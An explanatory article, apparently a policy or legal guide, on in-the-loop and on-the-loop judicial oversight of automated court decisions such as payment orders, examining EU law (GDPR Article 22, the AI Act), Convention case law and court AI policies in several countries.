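# Judge-on-the-loop and human-in-the-loop oversight of automated legal decisions

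## What it means for a judge to be in the loop or on the loop

When a court lets software prepare or make legal decisions, a judge can oversee them and stay responsible for them in two main ways. A judge in the loop reviews each output and approves, changes or rejects it before it takes effect. A judge on the loop lets the system's decisions take effect without approving each one, but monitors them, takes the cases that need a human, and can reverse decisions or stop the system.

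Suppose a wholesaler delivers €2,000 of coffee to a café. The café doesn't pay within the agreed 30 days, so the wholesaler files an online claim for a payment order (a court order to pay the sum, which the debtor can object to).

In one court, a program reads the claim and the invoice and drafts an order. A judge compares the draft with the file, then signs, amends or rejects the order. The court sends nothing to the parties until the judge has acted.

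In another court, the program issues the orders itself overnight. The next morning, a judge sees that it issued 400 orders and held back 12 claims, one of them because the debtor's address looked doubtful. The judge decides those 12 claims, opens a few of the 400 orders, and can reverse any order or switch the program off.

A third court runs the same program with nobody watching it. A judge meets the case only if the café appeals.

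The second and third courts look identical to the café owner, who in both cases receives an order that no judge has read. In the second court, a judge may still find a mistake without anyone complaining. In the third, a judge reviews the claim only if the owner complains, so an owner who never opens the envelope will never get that review.

### Where the terms come from

The loop metaphor originally came from engineering. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), a critique of the metaphor, points to early diagrams of remotely supervised machines. In these diagrams, sensors send readings to a controller, the controller sends instructions back to the moving parts, and a human joins this circuit to watch and correct it.

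"On the loop" spread through military writing about drones. In the *Air Force UAS Flight Plan* (2009), its plan for unmanned aircraft systems, the US Air Force expected humans to move from being in the loop to being on it, "monitoring the execution of certain decisions". They would still be able to override the aircraft and change its level of autonomy mid-mission. In *Losing Humanity* (2012), Human Rights Watch sorted robotic weapons into three classes. An in-the-loop weapon fires only on a human command, an on-the-loop weapon selects targets and fires under an operator who can override it, and an out-of-the-loop weapon selects targets and fires without human input. Human Rights Watch (2013) matched the on-the-loop class to the US Defense Department's term "human-supervised autonomous weapon system".

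The terms entered civilian policy in 2019 through the ethics guidelines of the EU's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence. The European Commission lists three approaches from those guidelines: human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command. *Civil Justice in the Age of AI* (Deputat, 2025), a thesis on automated decisions in civil courts, quotes the definitions. In the loop means human intervention in every decision cycle. On the loop means human intervention while the system is being designed and monitoring while it runs. In command means the ability to oversee the system's activity as a whole, including its social and legal effects, and to decide when and how to use it. Intervention during design is an addition to the military idea. It is useful for courts because much of what an on-the-loop judge can contribute comes before the first claim arrives, when someone has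 to settle which claims the program may decide and which it must hand over. Being in command is better suited to whoever runs the courts than to a judge with a list of cases.

The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" are used inconsistently in both military and court contexts. In the military article *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, Cowen and Williams (2021) give the on-the-loop user control only over planning the automation and reserve the power to start and stop it for the in-the-loop user. This is nearly the reverse of the Air Force's usage. Deputat's "on-the-loop" judge receives a complete draft decision and must approve or reject it, which is a judge in the loop under the expert group's definitions.

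*Judges-in-the-loop?* (Banks 2026) defines judges in the loop as those who review each output and decide whether to override, disregard or defer to it. "Judge-on-the-loop" seems to have no published definition, so it is worth asking what the term means in a particular tender or policy paper. The most workable meaning follows the legal scholar Melanie Fink, whom Deputat quotes on the EU's AI Act as saying that an on-the-loop human monitors and can intervene at any moment "but does not need to do so". By that definition, a judge is at most on the loop if a court order binds the parties whether or not a judge has looked at it.

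### How the models differ

| | Judge in the loop | Judge on the loop | Judge only on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the judge acts | Before each decision takes effect | At the design stage, then on referred cases, samples and warnings | After a party appeals |
| What the judge sees | The file and the draft | Referred files, some others, and figures for the rest | The file under appeal |
| If the judge does nothing | No order issues | The order stands | The order stands |
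| Author of the decision | The judge who signs | The court, with a judge answerable for the system | The court, with no judge answerable for the system |
| What makes the work grow | Every new case | Referred cases and checks | Appeals |

The most important row is the one on what happens when the judge does nothing. Wilson and colleagues think the loop metaphor obscures more than it explains, and would rather ask whether a machine acts unless someone stops it or waits until someone tells it to act. If an in-the-loop judge is ill or overloaded, claims pile up and the wholesaler waits for its money. Everyone can see the delay, and the wholesaler will complain. But orders keep going out at the same speed when an on-the-loop judge stops paying attention, so nothing looks wrong.

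Wilson and colleagues also object that a robot's control loop returns the results of each action to the controller, while a decision system usually has no such return path. This objection applies to courts with some force. If a café pays a mistaken order because €2,000 isn't worth a fight, the court receives no signal that anything went wrong. An on-the-loop judge therefore sees only what someone has arranged for the judge to see. A court that has arranged nothing is using the third model, even if it calls its oversight something else.

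It is harder to say who authored a decision than the table suggests. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, insist on separating prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. Under that scheme, the program recommends an order, which becomes a decision when the in-the-loop judge signs it. The signature makes the judge the formal author but doesn't show who did the thinking. Nathalie Smuha, a legal scholar interviewed for the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Automated decision-making in courts of law*, distinguishes judicial decision-making systems from judicial support systems, and adds that a support system can still affect the outcome without making the final decision. Sourdin (2018), in *Judge v Robot?*, had drawn a similar distinction between technology that replaces the judge and technology that supports or supplements them. Decision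 support, meaning software that informs or drafts a decision which a human then makes, is on the safer side of both distinctions, but a judge who adopts a draft's account of the facts has let the program choose which facts to mention.

A judge on the loop writes a policy that sets when the program may issue an order and when it must stop, but nobody considers the individual claim. A café owner who asks which judge decided a claim can therefore get the name of the person responsible for the system, but not of anyone who read the file.

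The main attraction of putting a judge on the loop is the reduced workload. *Keeping the Human Involved*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported a similar argument from an Air Force colonel, who said that having one pilot fly one aircraft can't continue, so one pilot must take charge of a fleet. To use invented but plausible figures, if a court receives 30,000 invoice claims a year and a judge reads each for ten minutes, in-the-loop review would take 5,000 hours, more than three judges' work at 1,500 hours a year each. If the program instead issued the orders, referred 3% of the claims to a judge for half an hour each, and a judge read another 300 at random for ten minutes each, the referrals would take 450 hours and the random checks 50. That total of 500 hours excludes the time spent monitoring the program's figures.

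The time saved depends almost entirely on the share of cases the program refers to judges. If it refers a third of the claims, the judges work 5,000 hours, the same as before.

### When approval takes seconds

The in-the-loop court would also spend 500 hours if its judges gave each draft one minute, and 83 hours if they gave each draft ten seconds. A court under pressure can get most of the time savings of the on-the-loop model without changing any rule, by approving drafts faster.

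One example from the weapons literature is the C-RAM, an American system that shoots down incoming rockets and shells. Human Rights Watch quotes a US Army publication in which a human operator certifies each target, which would put the operator in the loop. It also quotes the robotics writer Peter W. Singer, who said that the operator has only a veto and half a second to use it, and that few people are willing to challenge the machine. Partly for reasons like this, Human Rights Watch counted on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous when the supervision was too limited to matter.

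The judge who approves a draft in ten seconds is formally in the loop, because nothing happens until the judge acts. But ten seconds is only enough to take in the names and the sum, and perhaps notice something odd. Otherwise the draft goes through. In practice this is the on-the-loop model, monitoring with a power to intervene, and a poor version of it. A court that had openly chosen that model would have written rules for referring difficult claims and would draw samples for full review. This court does neither, and its records list every case as decided by a judge. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, weakens the check further.

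A quick review isn't necessarily an empty one, since some checks, such as whether a form has a signature, take only seconds. It matters more whether the judge has had time to read what the decision depends on. The European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice, a Council of Europe body, wants judicial AI to stay "under user control". *Operationalising human oversight of AI-supported judicial decision-making*, from the Dutch research project AlgoSoc, explains what this requires: the user must be informed and autonomous, and able to review both the automated decision and the data behind it. For the coffee claim, this means opening the invoice. A high approval rate does little to distinguish good review from bad, because a judge who changes one draft in a hundred may have an excellent program or may have stopped reading.

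The reviewer's experience also matters. In *Beyond "Human in the Loop"*, Judge Scott Schlegel says he has often used the phrase himself but now worries that people take it to mean any human will do, whatever their experience. Some judges already use a program called Learned Hand, which uses the case documents to produce what its maker calls a first draft of a tentative ruling. According to the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, court officials stress that judges have to review and edit these drafts. This formally puts the judge in the loop, but whether it does so in practice depends on how long the judge spends on a draft and whether the judge could have written the ruling unaided.

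### Three kinds of software and their errors

"The system" can be any of several quite different things, and the kind of review that catches one program's mistakes can miss another's.

Rule-based software applies conditions that a person wrote down. For example, if the due date has passed and no payment is on record, it adds interest at the set rate and issues the order. A mistake in a rule affects every case the rule covers. If the programmer counts interest from the invoice date when the law counts it from the due date 30 days later, then at 8% a year the café pays about €13 too much, and so does every other debtor with a €2,000 invoice on the same terms. A judge approving orders one at a time could easily miss this error in ten thousand orders, which would add up to more than €130,000. But a judge who carefully recalculates a single order will find it, and correcting the program once fixes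 every later order. The software also typically fails in situations that nobody wrote a rule for, such as when a café has paid in part and returned the rest of the coffee.

Machine learning models learn from examples, so a judge has no written rule to inspect. A court might train a model on past claims to predict which debtors will dispute the debt, so that those claims go to a judge. The model will be right about most claims and wrong about some, and it will be wrong more often where past claims of that type were rare or past practice was skewed. A judge can learn little from one wrong prediction, because a pattern of errors shows up only across many cases, and only if someone finds out the right answer in each.

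Language models, which generate text, are also learned systems, but they can make errors that are especially hard for a reviewing judge to catch. A draft may state that the café acknowledged the debt in an email when the file contains no such email. Because the false sentence reads as well as the true ones around it, the judge can find the error only by checking the draft against the file. A model may also produce different drafts from the same claim, so one correct draft is weaker evidence that the next will be correct than it would be with fixed rules.

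Many real systems will mix the three. If a language model misreads €2,000 on a scanned invoice as €20,000, the rule-based part will correctly calculate the interest on the wrong amount.

### The stages of a case

A civil case passes through roughly these stages, and a court can choose a different form of oversight for each:

- **Filing:** the wholesaler submits the claim and pays the fee.
- **Service:** the café receives the papers.
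- **Case management:** the court sets deadlines and decides who will handle the claim.
- **Fact-finding:** the court establishes whether the coffee arrived and whether it was drinkable.
- **Applying the law:** the court works out what the café owes on those facts.
- **Judgment:** the court issues a binding decision.
- **Enforcement:** an officer of the court, or a bank acting on an order, collects the money.
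- **Appeal:** a higher court reviews the decision.

An undisputed claim skips some of these, and the order varies between countries. A judge's role can also differ from stage to stage, so calling a whole court "in the loop" is not very informative. The coffee claim might pass an automatic check at filing that no judge looks at, go through service under a judge's general supervision, and reach a judge for individual approval only at judgment. Mistakes at one stage can also affect later decisions. If the program records that the café received the papers when they went to its old address, the judge at the end sees a draft order that looks correct and a debtor who seems to have ignored the claim.

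## Checking what the law allows

A court that wants to automate the coffee claim should ask its lawyers four questions, in this order. Does the law require a human judge? Does the program's output already count as a decision, whatever a judge does with it afterwards? Is the program high-risk under the EU's AI Act? Who has to oversee the program? A clear "yes" to the first question rules out an on-the-loop design, so it makes little sense to begin with the AI Act.

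Only some of the texts cited on automated legal decisions bind courts. EU regulations and national statutes do, and so does the European Convention on Human Rights in its 46 member states. The recitals of an EU regulation (the numbered paragraphs before its articles) help judges interpret it but create no duties. European Commission guidelines, UN reports and policy statements have even less force. The passages that come closest to banning automated judgments are mostly in recitals, reports and policy statements.

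### Does the law require a human judge?

National law comes first because it can be stricter than the Convention. Germany's Basic Law, for example, entrusts judicial power to judges, which seems to mean that a judge must issue a contested judgment. This is less clear for a payment order, since an order that the debtor can defeat with a short objection may not be an exercise of judicial power. If national law already lets a clerk issue such orders, the constitutional objection to letting a program issue them is weaker, though a clerk can at least notice that something looks odd.

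Article 6 of the Convention gives everyone the right to a fair and public hearing, within a reasonable time, before an "independent and impartial tribunal established by law". It applies to criminal charges and to disputes over civil rights and obligations, including a dispute over a €2,000 debt. The text doesn't mention humans, as its drafters had no reason to do so in 1950.

So the argument for a human judge has to be that the word "tribunal" implies one. *Prawo do bycia sądzonym przez człowieka*, a journal article whose Polish title means "the right to be judged by a human", makes this argument about Article 6 and about the similar guarantee in Article 14 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty. It cites what human judges bring to a case, including reasoned judgment and empathy. It also proposes that states make the requirement explicit, which implies that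 a court could read the present texts differently.

The case law offers firmer support. In *Guðmundur Andri Ástráðsson v Iceland* (2020), the European Court of Human Rights held that a tribunal by definition consists of judges selected on merit, meaning both technical competence and moral integrity. It's hard to see how a program could have moral integrity. Independence is also a problem. A justice minister can't tell a judge how to decide the coffee claim, but if the ministry runs the program, an official can alter thousands of decisions by changing a threshold.

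Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, takes the same side. Her report to the UN General Assembly, *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems* (2025), covers the promises and pitfalls of court AI. According to the UN press release, carried by Scoop as *States Must Avoid Techno-Solutionism, Keep Judges In Control Of AI Use*, her position is that the right to an independent and impartial tribunal "requires access to a human judge". A special rapporteur's view doesn't bind states, though courts may find it persuasive. The word "access" also allows more automation than it seems to, because a café owner who can get a human judge by asking for one has access to a judge, even if a program issued the original order.

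That is close to the contrary reading, which rests on cases about decisions by bodies that aren't courts. In *Albert and Le Compte v Belgium* (1983), professional bodies had disciplined two doctors. The Strasbourg court held that such a body needn't satisfy Article 6 if the person can then go to a judicial body that does and that has full jurisdiction, meaning it can re-decide the facts as well as the law. In *Öztürk v Germany* (1984), the court accepted that an administrative authority may punish minor traffic offences on the same condition. If an official with no judicial independence can fine a driver subject to later review, it seems odd to forbid a program from issuing a payment order subject to later review.

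*De Cubber v Belgium* (1984) poses a serious difficulty for this reading. A judge had investigated a defendant and then sat at his trial, and the Belgian government defended this by pointing to the later appeal. The Strasbourg court refused to extend its reasoning about professional and administrative bodies to an ordinary criminal court. A state that sets up a court of first instance has to give people a proper tribunal there. So a court that automates its own judgments is in a worse legal position than an agency that automates its fines, because the court can't easily claim to be an administrative body.

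All of these judgments concerned human decision-makers, so each side is arguing by analogy. The answer probably depends most on what happens when the debtor objects and on whether the debtor had a real chance to object. If an objection cancels the order and the claim starts again before a judge, the program's output is more like a formal demand than a judgment, and *De Cubber* applies with less force. If the debtor can only appeal on points of law, no one with full jurisdiction ever considers whether the coffee arrived. People can waive their Article 6 rights, but only knowingly, so a café owner whose papers went to an old address has not waived them by failing to object.

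Article 6 probably guarantees that a party can reach a human judge, but not that a judge signs every decision. The European payment order regulation gives some support to this reading for one EU procedure, since it lets a court examine applications automatically. Relying on the same reading for a disputed claim would be rash.

### Is the output itself a decision?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, applies to courts as well as companies, although data protection authorities can't supervise courts acting in their judicial capacity. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal effects on them, as a payment order does, or similarly significant effects.

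Article 22 protects only natural persons. It covers the café owner if she trades in her own name, but not if she has set up a company, even though the company gets the identical order. In practice, a court that handles both kinds of debtor in one system will have to design it to meet Article 22 for sole traders.

An in-the-loop court cannot safely assume that Article 22 is irrelevant, even though its judges sign every order. The reason is the 2023 ruling in *OQ v Land Hessen* (case C-634/21), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which has the last word on EU law.

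SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay loans. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held on her and asked it to erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied decision support and that its customers made the actual decisions.

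The CJEU rejected this. Article 22 applies to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to cover a score. They relied on the German court's finding that a low score led the bank to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases. Where a score plays such a determining role, calculating it is already the decision. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, the law would have a gap, because the agency could say it decided nothing and the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

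Suppose a program drafts 10,000 payment orders, and judges sign 9,990 of them unchanged after about ten seconds each. A debtor could argue that the judges draw on the drafts at least as strongly as the banks drew on SCHUFA's scores, so the draft is already the decision when a judge signs it as a formality. If that argument succeeds, the court has been making automated decisions despite the judges' signatures.

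The analogy isn't perfect. SCHUFA and the bank were separate organisations, and the CJEU was partly concerned that people might not get the information they needed from either. A court that runs its own program can answer questions about it, unless a contractor keeps the details secret, which would make the two situations rather similar. The outcome in SCHUFA also depended on a factual finding about what banks did with low scores, which Verfassungsblog (2023) identified as the reason the score counted as a decision. A court's approval rate would not show whether judges review the drafts, since most undisputed invoices are owed and a judge who checks each one may still agree with 9,990 drafts. A court that wants to defend its in-the-loop design therefore needs records of what its judges opened and for how long, as well as what they signed.

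It's also debatable whether Article 22 covers a simple rule-based order. Recital 71 of the GDPR describes decisions that evaluate "personal aspects" of someone, such as their reliability or economic situation, and a program that reads a due date and adds interest doesn't do that. But this condition appears only in the recital, not in the article itself, so it would be unwise to design a system around it. Using a learned model to predict which debtors will dispute a claim is clearly profiling, which the GDPR defines as using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. If a low score means a claim skips the judge, the routing score may itself be an Article 22 decision under the reasoning in SCHUFA.

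Automated orders can still be lawful in some cases. The CJEU reads Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it, with three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the organisation using the data, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises it. A court has no contract with the café owner, and consent from someone it is about to order to pay would be worth little, so the court needs a law that authorises the decision. That law must contain suitable safeguards, which the CJEU says include at least the rights to obtain human intervention, express one's point of view and challenge the decision. The CJEU also expects measures that reduce errors and prevent discrimination. Under Article 23, national law may restrict some GDPR rights to protect court proceedings, so the court's lawyers should check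 for such restrictions too.

A court that openly puts its judges on the loop knows that it needs a statute and will presumably ask for one. A court with hurried in-the-loop review looks more cautious but may well be breaking the law. It thinks that its judges make the decisions, so it has probably never asked for a statute, and it has none to rely on if a debtor persuades a higher court that the judges only sign.

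### Is the system high-risk?

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, works somewhat like EU product safety law. It bans a few uses of AI and attaches duties to others it classes as high-risk. It doesn't authorise courts to automate anything. *The AI Act from the perspective of administrative law* notes that, for government agencies, the Act doesn't directly address the legal basis that automated decisions need. A system can therefore comply with the Act and still be unlawful under Article 22 of the GDPR or a national constitution.

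The AI Act may not apply to the court's program. Recital 12 excludes software that only executes rules written entirely by people, which seems to cover the interest calculator. The boundary isn't sharp, because an annex added in 2026 lists expert and knowledge-based systems among the types of AI that fall under the Act. Article 22 of the GDPR applies to automation whether or not it involves AI. A court with purely rule-based software may therefore have no duties under the AI Act but still need a statute to satisfy the GDPR.

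If the program is AI, the relevant provision is point 8(a) of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. According to the text on the legal site SpringLex, it covers AI used by a judicial authority or on its behalf to assist it "in researching and interpreting facts and the law" and in applying the law to concrete facts. Unlike some other entries in the annex, the point isn't limited to natural persons, so it protects the café whether or not the café is a company.

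A program that issues orders by itself doesn't obviously "assist" a judge, so it is unclear from that word whether the Act covers it. It would be strange for the Act to regulate a tool that drafts decisions but not one that issues them, and the European Commission doesn't appear to read it that way. The Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, a web page of worked examples, includes a system that generates "(draft) decisions" in small claims or undisputed payment orders. Because "draft" is in brackets, the example fits both kinds of program. The Commission classes this system as high-risk and allows it no exemption.

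Exemptions do exist for other tools. Under Article 6(3), quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, an Annex III system isn't high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it doesn't materially influence the outcome. It has to meet at least one of four conditions, such as performing only a narrow procedural task, preparing for an assessment, or improving work that a human has already finished. Separately, *Recital 61* keeps "purely ancillary administrative activities", such as anonymising judgments, out of the high-risk class altogether. The Commission's examples apply to the coffee claim like this:

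| Task | Commission's view | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Checking that the wholesaler paid the court fee | Not a high-risk use | |
| Sorting the claim by type | Exempt | Recommending whether to admit the claim, beyond technical checks |
| Finding the café's address and sending the papers | Not a high-risk use | |
| Assigning the claim to a judge | Not a high-risk use | Also assessing whether the court has jurisdiction |
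| Building a searchable timeline of the evidence | Not a high-risk use | Evaluating the evidence or drawing conclusions from it |
| Picking precedents that fit the facts | High-risk | |
| Drafting the payment order | High-risk | |
| Checking a judge's finished draft for overlooked facts | Exempt | Suggesting how to answer a factual question |

Most of this is sensible, but the treatment of addresses is hard to accept for undisputed claims, where a wrong address can decide the case even if someone supervised the drafting carefully. A court is free to supervise its address software as strictly as its drafting software, even though the Commission wouldn't require it.

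Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system's classification depends on its intended purpose, so adding a judge to review its output doesn't lower the classification. Human involvement can matter only as evidence that the system's own task is narrow or preparatory. The in-the-loop and on-the-loop courts therefore both have a high-risk system if they use AI to produce payment orders. A supplier can't avoid the classification by splitting the program into a fact extractor, a precedent finder and a text generator, each harmless alone, because the Commission would assess the combination. An exempt tool also loses its exemption if it profiles people, so a claim sorter that predicts how a particular debtor will behave would be high-risk.

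The European Commission published these guidelines as a draft on 19 May 2026, and the consultation ran until 23 July. The Commission acknowledges that they aren't binding and that only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively. A court could defend a different classification, but this would be risky because the regulator's example fits the court's program almost exactly.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet either. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, sets 2 December 2027 as the date for Annex III systems. Systems already in service by then generally come under the Act only once their design changes significantly. However, providers and users of high-risk systems meant for public authorities, which presumably include courts, must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A court that launches its payment order program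 in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before the Act requires any oversight of it. Article 6 of the Convention and Article 22 of the GDPR, however, apply from the first order.

### Who must oversee it?

The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 14 requires the provider to build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign that oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A court that develops its own system has both sets of duties. Other duties for high-risk systems include assessing their effects on fundamental rights under Article 27 and meeting standards of accuracy and security under Article 15.

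It isn't always obvious who the deployer is. According to Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration*, sixteen arbitral institutions wrote to the Commission in July 2026 to warn that its draft guidelines risked putting duties on the wrong actors and obscuring who answers for a decision. They were concerned about the division of roles between the institution that administers a case and the tribunal that decides it. Public courts have a similar problem whenever a ministry or court service runs the computers and judges decide the cases.

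Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires the overseer to be a judge, so under the Act a trained official could fill the role. The reason for choosing a judge is independence from the government. If a ministry official can reverse an order or pause the program after a ruling against a government department, the government can influence the court's decisions. Satterthwaite similarly wants the judicial branch to be responsible for adopting any innovation that might affect judges' decisions.

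Can a judge satisfy Article 14 from on the loop? Going by its wording, yes. The overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

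Nothing on this list requires anyone to approve an order before it goes out. The power to reverse an output makes most sense when the output has already had some effect. Elsewhere, Article 14 does require advance approval. It generally forbids any action based on remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, until at least two people have verified the match. The legislators did not extend this requirement to courts.

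The wording is still hard to satisfy, because the oversight has to be effective and the judge has to be able to override the program in any particular situation. A court therefore can't claim to comply until the judge can reach individual cases through referrals, samples and complaints. A stop button and a monthly report would probably not be enough. A judge in the loop who spends ten seconds on each case might also fall short, because the judge has a duty to interpret the output correctly.

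Recital 61 is the strongest text against the on-the-loop model. Under it, AI may support judges' decision-making power but shouldn't replace it, and "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity." If this means a human must make every final decision, a judge must approve each payment order. A softer reading emphasizes the words "final" and "driven". On that reading, judges drive the process by setting when the program may issue an order, and the decision is final only after the debtor has had the chance to take the claim to a judge.

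The softer reading works for a café owner who objects, because a human then decides the claim. It works much less well if she doesn't object, because the program's order becomes final when the time limit runs out, and no human has considered it. Her silence could count as the final decision if she read the papers and knew that she owed the money, but not if the papers never reached her. The sentence is a recital, so it can't forbid the design by itself. But the CJEU would probably use it to resolve a doubt about Article 14, so a court planning for the long term should allow for the stricter reading, for example by keeping the ability to switch individual approval back on.

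### Court rules and policies outside the EU

England and Wales are bound by the European Convention but not by the AI Act. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, dated 9 October 2026, calls for a "cautious but positive" approach in which AI supports judicial decision-making without replacing it. The statement guides senior judges in their work with the Ministry of Justice and the court service (HMCTS) on adopting AI, but it isn't legislation. HMCTS (2026) likewise promises in its April plan that AI won't replace people or judicial decisions. The uses it is exploring are transcription, case summaries, search and anonymisation.

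The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) also applies to individual judges there, as well as their clerks and assistants. It makes any use of AI subject to the judiciary's duty to protect the integrity of justice. Hogan Lovells' *Judicial AI guidance updated* notes that Lord Justice Birss, in a statement issued with the guidance, stressed that judges are personally responsible for material produced in their name. That responsibility fits an in-the-loop judge much better than an on-the-loop judge, who never sees most of the orders.

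On its face, this policy permits a drafting tool and rules out a program that issues judgments. Whether it rules out automatic payment orders depends, as in Germany, on whether such an order is a judicial decision or an administrative step. Binding law also applies. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the British version of Article 22, which now treats a decision as solely automated when there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. This wording addresses the ten-second signature more directly than the EU text does, and British courts won't need an analogy with credit scores to ask what the judge contributed.

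Some court systems go further than England's. In July 2025, the High Court of Kerala, in southern India, issued a policy that forbids the trial courts below it to use AI tools to arrive at findings, reliefs, orders or judgments. The High Court supervises those courts and can discipline people who break the policy. The policy would rule out AI-generated orders even with a judge on the loop, and it would leave little room for in-the-loop drafting of anything more than routine text.

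In California, Rule 10.430 of the Rules of Court required any court that allows generative AI (the kind that produces text or images) to adopt a policy on it by 15 December 2025. The rule is binding, but it covers judges only for tasks outside their adjudicative role. Standard 10.80, which is advisory, covers their use of generative AI in deciding cases. So the binding rule applies to a clerk who uses a language model to write a memo, and the advisory standard applies to a judge who uses one to draft a ruling. Neither covers a rule-based program that issues orders.

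UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, published *Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems in Courts and Tribunals* in December 2025, with human oversight among their principles. The guidelines are not binding. They are mainly useful in countries with no rules of their own, where courts can give the principles some force by adopting them as local policy.

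## Deciding which stages and cases to automate

Where the law allows automation, a court has to decide which stages of a case a program may handle, and then which kinds of case may pass through those stages without a judge. It makes sense to start with the stages, because even a murder trial includes work that needs no judge, such as typing up a transcript, and the coffee claim can include work that needs one.

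### Dividing the work

There is a good argument for giving each task entirely to a program or entirely to a judge, rather than letting AI help with almost everything and keeping a judge in the loop throughout. Many courts are inclined toward the second approach, which looks like a safe compromise between using no AI and using no judges.

The argument starts from the observation that people supervising a program tend to assume it thinks as they do, so they look for human mistakes and miss others. They are worst at catching its mistakes in tasks they do badly themselves, which are often the tasks they most want to hand over. For example, some software is supposed to detect lies from tiny facial expressions. Judges are poor at spotting liars, so they would have little basis for overruling it. People also pay less attention the longer a program seems to work, and they lose skills they no longer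 use.

Having a judge in the loop makes it easier to accept a mediocre program. A court that would never let a program issue judgments by itself may accept the same program as an assistant, assuming the judge will catch its mistakes. If the judge doesn't, the program is deciding cases even though the court didn't think it was good enough to.

Sir Geoffrey Vos, who as Master of the Rolls leads the English and Welsh civil courts, gave the lecture *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary* in August 2026 (Vos, 2026). He finds the line between machine-made and machine-assisted decisions the most difficult problem, because AI can assist a judge much faster than the judge can check the assistance. He expects that a judge given 1,000 recommended decisions to review will end up approving them.

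In a clean division of work, the program produces the transcript, once the court has tested its accuracy, and the judge decides whom to believe. Some tasks, such as drafting a judgment, can't be divided this way. Almost every paragraph of a judgment mixes facts, law and evaluation, so the court should openly choose whether a person or a program writes it, even if that means banning AI from the job. A milder proposal would let courts mix human and machine work if they first publish a justification, with evidence that their form of human oversight works. That would stop the worst ideas, but a court under pressure could probably write a plausible justification.

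The boundary between tasks isn't always obvious. One practical test is whether someone could mark the program's work right or wrong without knowing who should win the case. A clerk can check a transcript against the recording, or an interest calculation against the relevant dates. Nobody can fully check a summary this way, because what belongs in it depends on what turns out to matter in the case.

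### The stages in turn

| Stage | What a program could do | What an error does | Can the court undo it? | Suitable oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filing | Check the fee and the form | The claimant may miss a time limit | Yes, if it can backdate the claim | On the loop, with staff confirming rejections |
| Service | Find the address and send the papers | The debtor doesn't know about the claim | Yes, once the debtor finds out | On the loop, with staff checking doubtful addresses |
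| Listing and allocation | Set hearing dates and assign judges | A party waits longer or gets a less suitable judge | It can change the judge but can't give back the time | On the loop, under published rules |
| Summarising evidence | Shorten the file | The judge never learns of a fact | Only if someone notices | Judge reads the originals on disputed points |
| Fact-finding | Match invoices to payments | A party loses on false facts | Partly, as appeal courts rarely hear witnesses again | On the loop for undisputed records, otherwise a judge |
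| Choosing precedents | Search for similar cases | The judge applies the wrong rule | On appeal, if a party can afford one | In the loop, alongside the parties' own research |
| Applying the law | Calculate sums and check fixed conditions | A party pays or receives the wrong amount | Usually, by ordering repayment | On the loop for arithmetic, a judge for discretion |
| Judgment | Issue standard orders | A wrong result binds the parties | Easily while the debtor can still object | On the loop if undefended, otherwise a judge |
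| Enforcement | Calculate balances and send reminders | A party loses money or property | The money, but not always the consequences | In the loop before any seizure |
| Appeal | Check deadlines | Earlier mistakes become permanent | Rarely | A judge decides |

Courts may feel the most pressure at filing. Lord Briggs, a UK Supreme Court judge, expects a "tsunami" of small and medium civil claims from people without lawyers. Briggs (2026) explains in *AI and Civil Justice* that free AI tools can turn a rambling account of a grievance into a passable claim within seconds, while court staff and judges need far longer to read it. If a program that checks these claims accepts a defective one, someone will probably notice later, but if it rejects a good one, the claimant may give up or miss the deadline for suing. So the program can safely accept claims by itself, but a person should confirm every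 rejection.

If documents are served at the wrong address, the debtor loses the chance to object, which is the main safeguard that makes automating the later stages tolerable. Service is therefore riskier to automate than other steps that look equally clerical.

Listing, or giving each case a hearing date, is already a candidate for AI. Legal Cheek's *Justice Sec Lammy unveils AI courts plan to tackle criminal case backlog* (2026) describes a planned tool to replace the pen-and-paper system that England and Wales still use. A court can move a bad date, but the delay may keep a defendant in custody for extra weeks. A tool designed to help courts finish as many cases as possible might also keep postponing slow ones, such as those that need an interpreter, even though nobody decided that those people should wait.

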